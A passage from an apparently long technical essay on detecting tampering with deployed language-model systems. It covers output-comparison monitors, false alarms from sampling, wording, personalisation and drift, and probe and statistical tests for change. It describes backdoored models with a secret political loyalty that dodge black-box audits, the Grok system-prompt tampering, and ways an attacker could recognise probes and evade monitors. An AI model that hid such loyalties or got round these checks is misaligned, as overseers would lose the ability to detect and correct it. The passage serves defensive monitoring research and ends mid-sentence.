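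The researchers then tried to detect the shortcut from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, which served as the normal cases, and tested them on hard questions with new names. One detector measured the Mahalanobis distance between a test question's activations and the normal ones, much as Hauskrecht's group compared patients.

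On Mistral, this detector had an average AUROC of 0.82. It scored 0.83 on questions where comparing outputs can't distinguish the shortcut from the correct method because both give the same answer. The researchers also tested an output-only check that repeated the question with "One answer is no" in between and measured how much the model's answer shifted. Its AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing. The name stays in the prompt when the question is repeated, so the model presumably keeps using the same method.

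Detectors that look inside the model were unreliable, however, and none worked on every task and model. For arithmetic tasks, the average AUROC across detectors ranged from 0.86 to 0.97 on the two models. On Llama, the average was 0.49 for questions about populations and 0.53 for questions about sentiment. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

The result also depends on how much the test data differs from the normal data. In an earlier write-up, EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, reported an average AUROC of 0.95 when every normal prompt used the name Alice and every quirky one used Bob. A detector could succeed there by noticing an unfamiliar name, and using a variety of names made some tasks harder. Access to a batch of unlabelled test cases raised the best average on Mistral to 0.94. Operators may therefore find more manipulation by analysing a day's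 traffic together than by judging each answer as it arrives.

### A bias in every answer

Comparison with past outputs has a limit that no distance measure or threshold can remove. Suppose an assistant has always favoured one supplier when customers ask what to buy. In a simplified model, the embedding of a new answer is

y = m + b + e

where m is the typical unbiased answer, b is the shift caused by the bias and e is ordinary variation. The embedding of a past answer to an equivalent question is y′ = m + b + e′. The difference between them is

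y − y′ = e − e′

If a new answer and all its neighbours have the same bias, the bias cancels out and they differ only by ordinary variation. If only a share p of the neighbours have it, the average difference still contains (1 − p)b, where b is the size of the bias. In the deep-research attack on STORM, 37% of reports mentioned the fictional name. If a record contained reports that mentioned the name in the same proportion, a comparison would keep about 63% of the shift.

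Scaling can make this worse. A strongly biased model may give nearly identical answers on a topic, so the usual distance between them is small. Even a slightly less biased answer could then get a high anomaly score.

RAVEN, the cross-model comparison by Min and colleagues, avoids this problem. It also treats unusual agreement within one model as suspicious, and measures this by the *semantic entropy* of six responses to the same prompt:

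H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of responses in the ith group of equivalent answers. If all six have the same meaning, H is 0. If one differs, H is 0.45, which is already above the limit of 0.3. RAVEN therefore considers a model suspicious only if its six answers agree completely. It then calculates a score:

S = 0.4 × confidence + 0.6 × divergence

Confidence and divergence both range from 0 to 100. Confidence is 100 when all six answers agree. Divergence reflects how many of the other models disagree and how strongly. If divergence were only the share that disagree, then at a confidence of 100, three of four other models disagreeing would give a score of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 75 = 85, just enough for an alarm, and two of four would give 70, which is too low.

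To test RAVEN, the researchers trained four models on 100 negative answers about a public figure, mixed with 100 ordinary answers on other subjects. The models then gave negative answers to 73% to 88% of new questions about that person. RAVEN flagged 71% to 100% of the prompts tested on that subject, depending on the model. A test that compared new answers with the same model's earlier ones would probably have flagged few of them, because the earlier answers would have been mostly negative too.

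But RAVEN also flagged models that nobody had deliberately altered. In a test of five ordinary models on 12 sensitive topics, it found unusual answers on nine of them. One version of Mistral, for instance, answered that there are no valid philosophical arguments for uncertainty about vaccines. The other four models disagreed, and the answer got the maximum score of 100. An alarm therefore shows that a model's answers are unusually uniform and differ from those of its peers, which may result from normal training. Min and colleagues treat the alarms as reasons to investigate, and they interpret patterns common to most models as likely products of shared data or society. RAVEN would therefore miss a bias that most models share.

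### Undisclosed loyalties

A model with an undisclosed loyalty secretly serves the interests of a particular person or organisation. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes an attempt to build and detect such models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to encourage harmful action when a user had extreme views and wanted to help a specific politician, and to behave normally otherwise.

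This loyalty appears in only some answers, but it still causes the problem of biased neighbours. The closest neighbours of a request that activates it are earlier requests of the same kind, if there are any, and the same model answered those with the same loyalty. Resampling the same model doesn't solve this.

Audits that questioned the models mostly failed. The researchers tried several methods, including asking directly about the loyalty and writing the start of the model's answer. None revealed the loyalty unless the auditor already knew the politician's name, and even then the best methods succeeded in two of ten attempts. The researchers also used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that holds test conversations with a model. The trained models generally looked no worse than the originals until the researchers gave Petri both the politician's name and the conditions that activated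 the loyalty. One reason was that the originals, especially the smallest, sometimes gave harmful advice too.

Unlike these auditors, a live monitor doesn't have to guess which question will activate the loyalty. When a user's request activates it, the monitor can send the same request to an independent model. If that model refuses and the first one encourages the user, the distance between their outputs should be large. The experiment didn't test this, but RAVEN's results with the public figure suggest it could work if the independent model doesn't share the loyalty.

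A test can also change the name in a request. The researchers gave Petri full knowledge of the loyalty and had it try the same kind of conversation with other politicians' names. The 7B model gave the loyal response much more often for the intended politician than for the others. In the simplified model above, b depends on the name, so it no longer cancels. An auditor would have to try many names, but a live monitor can start with the names in the request. The monitor would also need to allow for legitimate differences, since a correct answer about one politician's record shouldn't match the answer about another's. The evidence is thin, with only a few test runs for each politician.

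Someone with access to the training data may not need to compare outputs. The researchers mixed the planted conversations with ordinary ones, drew a random sample of 100, and had a language model rate how concerning each one was. When about 3% of the mixture was planted, three conversations got the highest rating, and one of them was a planted example that openly encouraged political violence. A person reviewing the top-rated conversations would have found it quickly. Subtler planted conversations could be much harder to spot.

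The system's past outputs can help detect a uniform bias only if some of them predate it. If someone alters a system prompt in June, answers from May can reveal the change if the monitor still compares new answers with them. If a loyalty was already in the model when the operator installed it, there are no earlier answers to use. The operator then needs to compare the model's answers with those of a model that doesn't share the loyalty or, if every available model shares it, with a reference that no model wrote, such as a product database or an expert's answers.

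## False alarms from ordinary variation in outputs

An untampered system also gives answers that differ from its earlier ones. The differences may be random, or they may be correct responses to a different user or an unusual case. Separating these causes is useful because a remedy for one often doesn't address the others, and most remedies make some attacks harder to detect.

### Random sampling

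A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called the *temperature*, T, determines how random the draw is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. If only two tokens are possible and their scores are 2 and 1, the second has a 27% chance at a temperature of 1 and a 3% chance at 0.3. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score. One different token can change all the later ones, because each token depends on the text before it.

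*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) tested travel recommendations for three airports and two kinds of traveller. The recommendations became more varied as the sampling temperature rose from 0.1 to 1.0, for all six combinations of airport and traveller.

Liang and colleagues measured what this does to false alarms. They kept LaCache's default cutoff of 0.70 and reran their 500 honest pairs at higher temperatures:

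| Temperature | Honest matches served | Average similarity of the openings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 92.8% | 0.870 |
| 0.3 | 93.1% | 0.861 |
| 0.7 | 91.5% | 0.848 |
| 1.0 | 87.9% | 0.828 |

Refusals of honest matches rose from 7.2% to 12.1%, mostly between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. The researchers recommend recalibrating at the temperature used in deployment. But their rule puts the cutoff at the 10th percentile of honest similarities, so recalibrating would only bring refusals down to about 10%. Getting back to 7.2% would take an even lower cutoff, which would let more poisoned answers through.

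### Numerical differences at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the same input can still produce different outputs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

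A server processes requests from many users together in a *batch*, and the fastest order of additions depends on the size of the batch. The same question can therefore get slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, this changes the chosen token only when the top two scores are nearly equal. A near-tie like this is likely somewhere in a long answer.

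Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are true. The most common text appeared only 78 times, so two completions picked at random would match less than 8% of the time, and a monitor that required identical text would flag nearly every repeat.

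How much outputs vary depends on the setup, including batch size and number format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt alone and in four different batches. The output changed only in the batch of eight, starting at token 58, and not in the larger batches of 32 and 128. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested number formats on a set of maths problems. More than 90% of the outputs differed somewhere between configurations in a common 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit format.

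The effect on correctness is much smaller. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, gave three models 150 tasks that required calling the right function with the right arguments. Over ten runs at temperature zero, 0.7% to 2.7% of tasks switched between correct and incorrect at least once. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) found a higher rate of 5.37% between two runs, ranging from 0% to 10.88% depending on the model, though a configuration change may explain part of it.

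### Wording and format

Similar inputs are rarely worded identically, so their outputs can also differ because the model is sensitive to wording. Chen and colleagues made harmless changes to the same 150 tasks, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general reminder to use the tools. Some individual results changed, although average accuracy stayed nearly the same.

They report that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. This ratio is misleading because it compares the spread of individual results with the spread of averages over 150 tasks, which is naturally much smaller. Their published figures imply roughly these shares of individual results that changed between correct and incorrect:

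| Model | Two runs with the same wording | Two runs with different wordings (median of six pairs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.3% | 3.5% |

So rewording mattered a lot for the smallest model and hardly at all for the larger Llama.

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions for each. On one multiple-choice benchmark, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28, when the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. When a language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.005.

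An average can stay stable while many individual answers change, and a monitor compares individual answers. People checked answers to 300 of the questions, and correctness was the same under all 12 versions for only 73% of them. The figure was 88% for short factual questions and 52% for difficult science questions. If correctness varied on the other 27%, 4.5% to 15% of all pairs of answers to the same question differed in correctness, depending on how evenly the 12 answers split. Rigid scoring exaggerates the problem, as Hua and colleagues argue, but these results don't show that the problem disappears without it.

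Liang and colleagues also tested changes in conversational wording. For example, two users might ask when the MacBook Pro got its retina display, one after opening with "Hey, quick question" and the other after explaining that she is trying to remember the history of Apple laptops. LaCache refused 12.3% of 300 such pairs, compared with 7.2% of plain paraphrases, even though the average similarity of the openings was slightly higher (0.880 against 0.870). An operator who tracked only the average would have missed the extra refusals. Wording of this kind mainly changes how an answer begins, so a monitor that compares whole answers may be less affected.

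### The user's history

Many assistants adapt to what they know about a user. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same questions into their own accounts. They compared the answers with those from the same models without user history. When asked to recommend companies, the models without history named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in users' accounts. Some of the gap may come from other differences between a chat product and direct model access, such as the product's system prompt.

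The researchers also gave the models 514 exam questions with simulated user histories or profiles. For 13% to 25% of the questions, depending on the model and method, at least one of ten simulated users got an answer that had not appeared in ten runs without user information. Ten more of those runs would also have produced some new answers, and the researchers don't report how many. Still, a reference record built from such runs would be a poor guide to what real users see.

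Personalisation isn't always legitimate. *Who's Asking?* (2025) argues that an assistant may adapt its phrasing to the user but should keep the facts the same. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that two models changed their answers based on signs of the user's identity, including answers about medical advice and eligibility for government benefits. If the test is meant to detect tampering, an alarm about such an answer is false, but it may still reveal a fault worth fixing.

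### Many good answers, and rare correct ones

Some requests, such as creative tasks, have no standard answer. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that differences between a model's responses to the same prompt accounted for 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in output quantity.

A monitor can mistake a less common good answer for a manipulated one. Suppose one in ten good holiday suggestions is a train journey. If the monitor compares a train suggestion with ten past responses to similar requests, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of them mentions a train. With 25 past responses, the chance falls to 7%, so comparing against more responses to similar requests reduces these false alarms.

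It helps much less when the answer is unusual because the case is unusual. Suppose one refund customer in 200 has closed the bank account she paid from, and the assistant correctly asks her to enter new account details on the shop's website. The chance that none of 25 neighbours had the same problem is 88%. With 100 neighbours, it is still 61%, and a single similar case among them wouldn't change the median distance. The answer also looks rather like the fraudulent request for card details.

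Such cases can make up a large share of the false alarms. If closed-account answers are 0.5% of all answers and the monitor flags every one, they account for half of the false alarms at an overall false alarm rate of 1%. A better approach is to store the account's status with each case and look for neighbours with the same status. If there are too few, the monitor should abstain and check the web address against an approved list.

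### Measuring the noise floor

The *noise floor* is the distance between repeated outputs of an untampered system given the same input. An operator can measure it, and the further variation between neighbours, as follows:

1. Draw a few hundred inputs from real traffic, keeping the earlier messages and user data that came with them.
2. Run each input about ten times on a copy of the system whose model, instructions and documents someone has checked. Use the deployed temperature and number format, and include busy and quiet periods. Turn off caches, which would return identical answers, and replace live tools with recorded results, so that the test doesn't issue ten refunds.
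3. Measure the output distance between every two answers to the same input.
4. Measure the output distance between answers to neighbouring inputs.
5. Calculate anomaly scores as the live monitor would, and set the threshold from the high end of their distribution.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, provide a way to separate the effect of wording from that of sampling. They sample several answers to each of several paraphrases, embed the answers and split the variance of the embeddings:

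total variance = average variance within a paraphrase + variance between the paraphrases' averages

The variance of a set of embeddings is the sum of the variances of their individual numbers. If every embedding has length 1, the variance within a paraphrase equals the average cosine distance between two independent answers to it, which is the noise floor. The total variance equals the average distance between answers to two independently chosen paraphrases. Suppose these distances are 0.03 and 0.05 for refund questions. Differences in wording then add 0.02, or 40% of the total. Lowering the temperature can remove at most the 0.03, so reducing the rest requires better neighbours or a different output distance.

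A reliable estimate of how much outputs vary between reruns needs more than two runs per input and more than a few dozen inputs. Chen and colleagues found that their estimates became much less certain with small sets of tasks. Refusals need separate treatment because a model that refuses every time looks perfectly consistent. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) leaves the variance undefined when a model gives fewer than two valid responses. The operator should record the settings and repeat the measurement when they change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists the model version, number format, batch size and hardware among the things to record.

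### Remedies and their cost in detection

Lowering the temperature reduces random variation, as the LaCache runs show, but not variation due to wording, personalisation or rare cases. It also makes unusually uniform answers a weaker sign of a hidden trigger, because honest answers hardly vary at temperature zero either.

An operator that runs its own model can remove the numerical differences too. Thinking Machines rewrote the low-level routines so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 Feynman completions came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. The slower routines let the operator replay a suspicious input on an approved copy of the system and check for an exact match. With the same software, hardware and context, any difference would show that something had changed. This check could catch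 even a single altered digit, which embedding distance would probably miss. It wouldn't catch a poisoned document if the replay used the same document.

Comparing meaning instead of wording prevents many false alarms about paraphrases, but the model that judges meaning can be inconsistent. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports a judge that changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judges, giving each one equivalent instructions in two wordings. One judge preferred the same response under both wordings on only eight of ten questions, and the other on only seven. A judge's instructions also affect which differences it ignores. For one benchmark, Hua and colleagues told their judge to ignore explanations and look only at the final answer. That suits an exam, but a monitor with the same instruction would miss a fraudulent link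 in the explanation.

Another option is to generate a second answer and raise an alarm only if both are unusual. Let q be the chance that the monitor flags an honest answer to a particular input. The false alarm rate is the average of q across inputs with one answer, and the average of q² with two independent answers. If q is 5% for every input, the rate falls from 5% to 0.25%. If q is 100% for one input in 20 and zero for the rest, the rate stays at 5%, because the monitor flags the same correct but rare answers both times.

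This rule can also dismiss real attacks. When an attacker altered one page per topic in the deep-research experiment, the fictional name appeared in 31% of Co-STORM's reports. If every run had the same chance of including it, a second report would omit the name 69% of the time, and the monitor would drop the alarm. With a poisoned cache, the fresh answer would look normal and the monitor would drop the alarm every time, even though a normal second answer is a reason to suspect the saved one.

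A second answer should therefore lower an alarm's priority but not cancel it. More samples allow a better comparison. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) describes a method for comparing model versions that queries each item ten times. It then uses a permutation test, which shuffles the results between versions to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

Setting a separate threshold for each task reduces false alarms where answers naturally vary but, like scaling, makes manipulated answers harder to catch on those tasks. If the operator raises the distance threshold for holiday suggestions from 0.30 to 0.50, any manipulated suggestion with a distance between those values passes unless the separate check on links and other fields catches it.

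### Uneven false alarms across groups

As with tasks, the false alarm rate can be acceptable overall but much higher for a small group, such as users who write in a dialect that is rare in the reference record. If the monitor holds back flagged answers, these users also wait for help more often.

*ConsistencyAI* (2025) shows how such a gap could arise. When users asked whether the US–Mexico border was secure, one model's answers fell into two clusters. Users whose answers discussed enforcement were 39 years old on average, and those whose answers discussed geography were 21. Another model gave minors simpler answers with analogies, such as comparing border documents to a library card, which moved the embeddings of those answers away from those of the answers to adults. If adults wrote most of the recorded questions, an honest answer to a child could look anomalous. The study didn't measure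 false alarm rates, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be.

To check for a gap, the operator can take honest outputs held out from calibration and calculate the false alarm rate by language, topic, account type and any other group it can identify. If the target is 5% and a group has 100 such outputs, 12 or more alarms would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. An operator that checks 50 groups of this size still has about a one-in-five chance of seeing this in at least one, so it should confirm the finding on new data. It should also count abstentions by group, because users whose questions have few neighbours may get no protection from the test.

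Many operators don't record users' traits, such as age or religion, and often they shouldn't. They can instead replay the same questions with different user self-descriptions, as in *Who's Asking?*, and count how often each version triggers an alarm.

Giving an affected group its own threshold would reduce false alarms for that group, but more manipulated answers to its members would go undetected. It is better to compare each answer with past answers to similar users, but only for style. If the monitor also compared facts only within a group, a model that had always given one religious group the wrong benefit rules would look consistent. The monitor should compare facts like these across all users with the same circumstances.

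## False alarms from drift, and telling drift from tampering

An operator can measure ordinary variation once and allow for it. *Drift* is a lasting change in the outputs, the inputs or the facts, and it makes the reference record less representative. After drift, legitimate answers keep triggering alarms until someone updates the record. But if the change was an attack, the operator who updates the record will store the attacker's answers as normal.

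### How each kind of change breaks the comparison

A new model version may reword nearly every answer. Suppose past refund answers are 0.05 apart, and the new version states the same policy in longer sentences that are 0.20 from the old ones. Each new answer scores 4, above the threshold of 3, although the policy is right. Past birthday poems were 0.40 apart, so if the new version's poems are 0.45 from the old ones, they score only 1.1. The first alarms after an update therefore tend to come from topics where the old answers were most uniform.

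New instructions can have the same effect with no change to the model. If the shop adds "end with a link to our help centre" to the system prompt, and the help centre has its own web domain, a check on link domains will flag every answer. New serving software (the programs that run the model) can also change the outputs. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that outputs from two installations of one model could differ greatly, even when a reputable provider ran one of them.

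The mix of inputs can change while the system stays the same. If the shop starts selling furniture, customers will ask about assembly, and the record will have no close matches for those questions. The answers may be correct, but the monitor will either abstain more often or compare them with answers to loosely related questions.

New facts make the recorded responses wrong. After the switch to ten-day refunds in the earlier example, the monitor flags the correct answer and passes the outdated "five days".

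A new mix of inputs changes P(x), how often each question comes up, but not P(y | x), how likely each answer is for a given question. A new model, new instructions, new facts and tampering all change P(y | x), so the distance between old and new answers can't distinguish an attack from an update.

### What a small shift does to the false alarm rate

Suppose honest anomaly scores follow a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from their mean. A 5% false alarm rate puts the threshold t at 1.645. If drift then raises every score by s, the new rate is

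false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t − s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A shift of half a standard deviation gives 1 − Φ(1.145), or about 13%. Stricter thresholds suffer more in proportion:

| Intended false alarm rate | After a shift of 0.5 | After a shift of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 13% | 26% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 1.8% |

In the earlier example with 100,000 outputs, a monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate raised 100 false alarms and 9 real ones. Drift of one standard deviation would increase the false alarms to about 1,800, with the same 9 real ones. Conformal p-values don't prevent this, because the new outputs no longer come from the same source as the calibration cases.

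Scores can also drift down, for instance after someone lowers the temperature. A downward shift of half a standard deviation cuts the 5% false-alarm rate to 1.6%. The threshold is then higher than it needs to be and lets more manipulated answers through, so an unexplained fall in the alarm rate is also worth investigating, even though it looks like an improvement.

### What the pattern of alarms reveals

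On a day with 10,000 untampered outputs, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate raises about 500 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 22. If an update shifts every score up by half a standard deviation of the scores, the count rises to about 1,260 and the median score rises by the same amount as the shift. If an attacker instead poisons one cache entry and 20 customers get its answer, the count rises to about 520, which is within normal variation, and the median doesn't move. The operator can find this attack only by noticing that 20 alarms share a question and a cache entry. The operator should therefore group alarms by topic, retrieved document, cache entry, server and version, and track the median score separately from the number of alarms.

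A wide rise in scores suggests drift and a narrow cluster suggests targeted tampering, but neither is proof. A new refund period can produce a narrow cluster with no attacker involved, and an attacker who alters the system prompt for all users can produce a wide rise.

According to an xAI statement that VentureBeat reproduces, someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". People who asked about unrelated subjects, such as why enterprise software is hard to replace, got passages about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process and promised extra checks, public system prompts and a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems miss.

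A comparison with earlier answers to similar questions would probably have flagged many of these replies, since their subject had changed. But the alarms would have come from many topics at once, as they do after a faulty update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that two months later Grok produced replies with Nazi references, some of them unprompted, and that the Grok team traced the behaviour to a code update on July 7. The operator needs a log of approved changes to tell that the first change was unauthorised and the second a mistake, because the replies alone don't show this.

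An altered prompt can also affect very few answers. Fortune (2025) reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee, without asking anyone for confirmation, told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. This would mainly have affected answers about misinformation, so the overall alarm rate might hardly have changed. Users found the instruction by reading the public system prompt. Comparing the running prompt with an approved copy would have caught both the February and the May changes more reliably than any comparison of answers.

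### Faults that affect only some requests

Innocent faults don't always produce a wide rise either. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and early September 2025:

- From August 5, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load made it worse, and 16% of requests went astray in the worst hour two days later.
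- From August 25, a misconfiguration occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an answer to an English question.
- A change deployed the same day exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions. The fault sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't investigate until late in the month. Its evaluations were noisy and missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users hadn't reported. The symptoms also differed between platforms, and when complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load change.

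A consistency test might not have done much better at first. If it had flagged every misrouted answer at the 0.8% stage, a 5% alarm rate would have risen to 5.8%. On 10,000 outputs that is about 76 extra alarms, or 3.5 standard deviations, which an operator who knew the usual rate precisely could notice. But many of the misrouted answers probably looked normal, so the test would probably have flagged fewer of them. Sorting the alarms by server would have helped more, because the extra alarms would have been concentrated on one group of machines. This is a good reason for the reference record to include which server handled each case. Anthropic's remedies include more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the live systems.

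### Sending the same questions again

The operator can rule out a new mix of inputs by sending a fixed set of *probe prompts* on a schedule and comparing the answers with the recorded ones. If live alarms rise while the probe answers stay the same, the customers' questions have probably changed, though the cause could also be a document or cache entry that none of the probes use.

Sending each probe by several routes narrows down the cause further:

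| Route | What a changed answer points to |
| --- | --- |
| Model alone, with a saved prompt | The model or its serving software |
| Live system prompt, with saved documents | Also the instructions |
| Complete live system | Also the documents, caches and tools |

If only the third answer has changed, the operator can leave the model alone and look at the documents, caches and tools.

A 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, made this kind of repeated testing well known. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) summarises it as finding that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially over several months in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour. However, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the study compared openly different versions. It therefore shows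 how responses can change with a new version, but not how often a supposedly fixed model changes.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues measured that directly. For more than four months they sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 *endpoints* (an endpoint is one model as one provider offers it online). They asked for one token of output together with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate a little between identical requests, so the researchers averaged them over 24 requests and compared each average with the one before:

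S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods, and n is the number of tokens observed. They reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean for that endpoint.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from zero on 19 OpenAI endpoints to 2.2 at Fireworks. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be stable. None of the four providers the researchers contacted confirmed a change. Two declined to share details and two didn't reply. Still, an operator that rents a model should plan for unannounced changes.

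The method costs an estimated $0.14 per endpoint per year, and it detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning (further training). An earlier project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. But the new method needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the output text. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token. If the two are exactly tied, the temperature formula from the previous section gives each a 50% chance. At a temperature of 0.01, a slight change to the model that adds 0.02 to one token's score raises that token's chance to 88%. If the leading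 token's score had been 1 higher than the other's, the same change would have had no visible effect.

To find border inputs, B3IT sends random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then records how often each answer occurs and later checks whether those frequencies have changed. For most of the production services the researchers tested, finding the inputs took fewer than 1,500 requests. They report that B3IT detects changes about as well as methods that use log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only methods.

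These probes may detect tampering even if they don't contain a backdoor's hidden trigger. Fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so a probe unrelated to the backdoor may still show that someone has replaced the approved model with a backdoored copy. However, neither method reveals what changed or why, and LoRA fine-tuning is harder to detect because it makes much smaller changes to the weights.

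Probes can also miss faults that affect few requests. When the Claude routing bug was misrouting 0.8% of requests, 100 probes would have had a 45% chance of all reaching the right servers. Anthropic's routing also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so an operator should send each probe as a new conversation. An attacker who recognises the probes can return the old answers to them, and a probe that is always the letter "x" is easy to recognise. Probes drawn from customers' real questions would be harder to recognise.

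### Comparing two batches of answers

One changed probe answer may be chance, so the operator needs to compare batches. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from a trusted source and from the system under test. The trusted source can be the same system at an earlier date. They then estimate the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

MMD = (average similarity within the old batch) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)

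Each average is taken over pairs of answers to the same prompt. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions where they have the same token or character. Suppose answers within each batch agree at 60% of positions. If answers from different batches also agree at 60%, the MMD is zero. If they agree at 45%, it is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.30.

A permutation test again shows whether chance could produce such a value. If only 8 of 1,000 random reshuffles of the two batches give an MMD of 0.30 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

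With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as storing the weights at lower precision or adding a hidden watermark to the text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The outputs of one provider's version of a small Llama model were about as far from the original's as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

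Later results are less favourable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that the test detected lower-precision copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is no better than guessing for a test with a 5% false alarm rate. On a benchmark of mostly subtle changes built by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, the test's AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.92 for log probabilities. The test detects a swapped model more reliably than a small alteration. Different serving software can also trigger it, so a positive result isn't evidence of an attack.

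Counting matches by position has another weakness for a monitor, because one extra word at the start of an answer shifts every later word out of position. The same formula works with embedding similarity, though Gao and colleagues didn't test that. The choice of prompts also matters, since a false answer about refunds will show up only if the set includes refund questions.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a newer method by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one answer per prompt from the system under test. The method typically draws 100 answers from a trusted copy of the model and uses the copy's token probabilities to rank the new answer against them. If both systems run the same model, the ranks spread evenly over many prompts. An operator with an approved copy could apply this to live questions as well as probes, but an operator that rents a closed model has no copy to use.

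### Adding up weak evidence over time

False alarms accumulate when a test runs on a schedule. An hourly test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 438 a year on an unchanged system. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* avoids this by using *e-values*, which are measures of evidence that average at most 1 if nothing has changed. The monitor can multiply the e-values from successive batches and raise an alarm when the product reaches 20. On an unchanged system, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. If each batch after a change gives an e-value of 1.5, the product passes 20 at the eighth batch.

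A *cumulative-sum chart* (CUSUM) also adds up evidence, and it suits the stream of live alarms. It keeps a running total

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + fₙ)

and signals drift when the total reaches a limit h. Here fₙ is positive if the monitor flags the nth output and negative if it doesn't. The best weights depend on the change the operator wants to detect. *Many Steps into One*, which uses such charts to find outdated cached answers, calculates that for a failure rate rising from 5% to 25%, a failure should count about seven times as much as a success. Those rates nearly match the effect of a full standard deviation of drift on a 5% threshold, so the monitor can use +7 for a flagged output and −1 for any other.

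Suppose h is 20 and the monitor flags the 3rd, 7th, 9th and 12th of 12 outputs. The total runs

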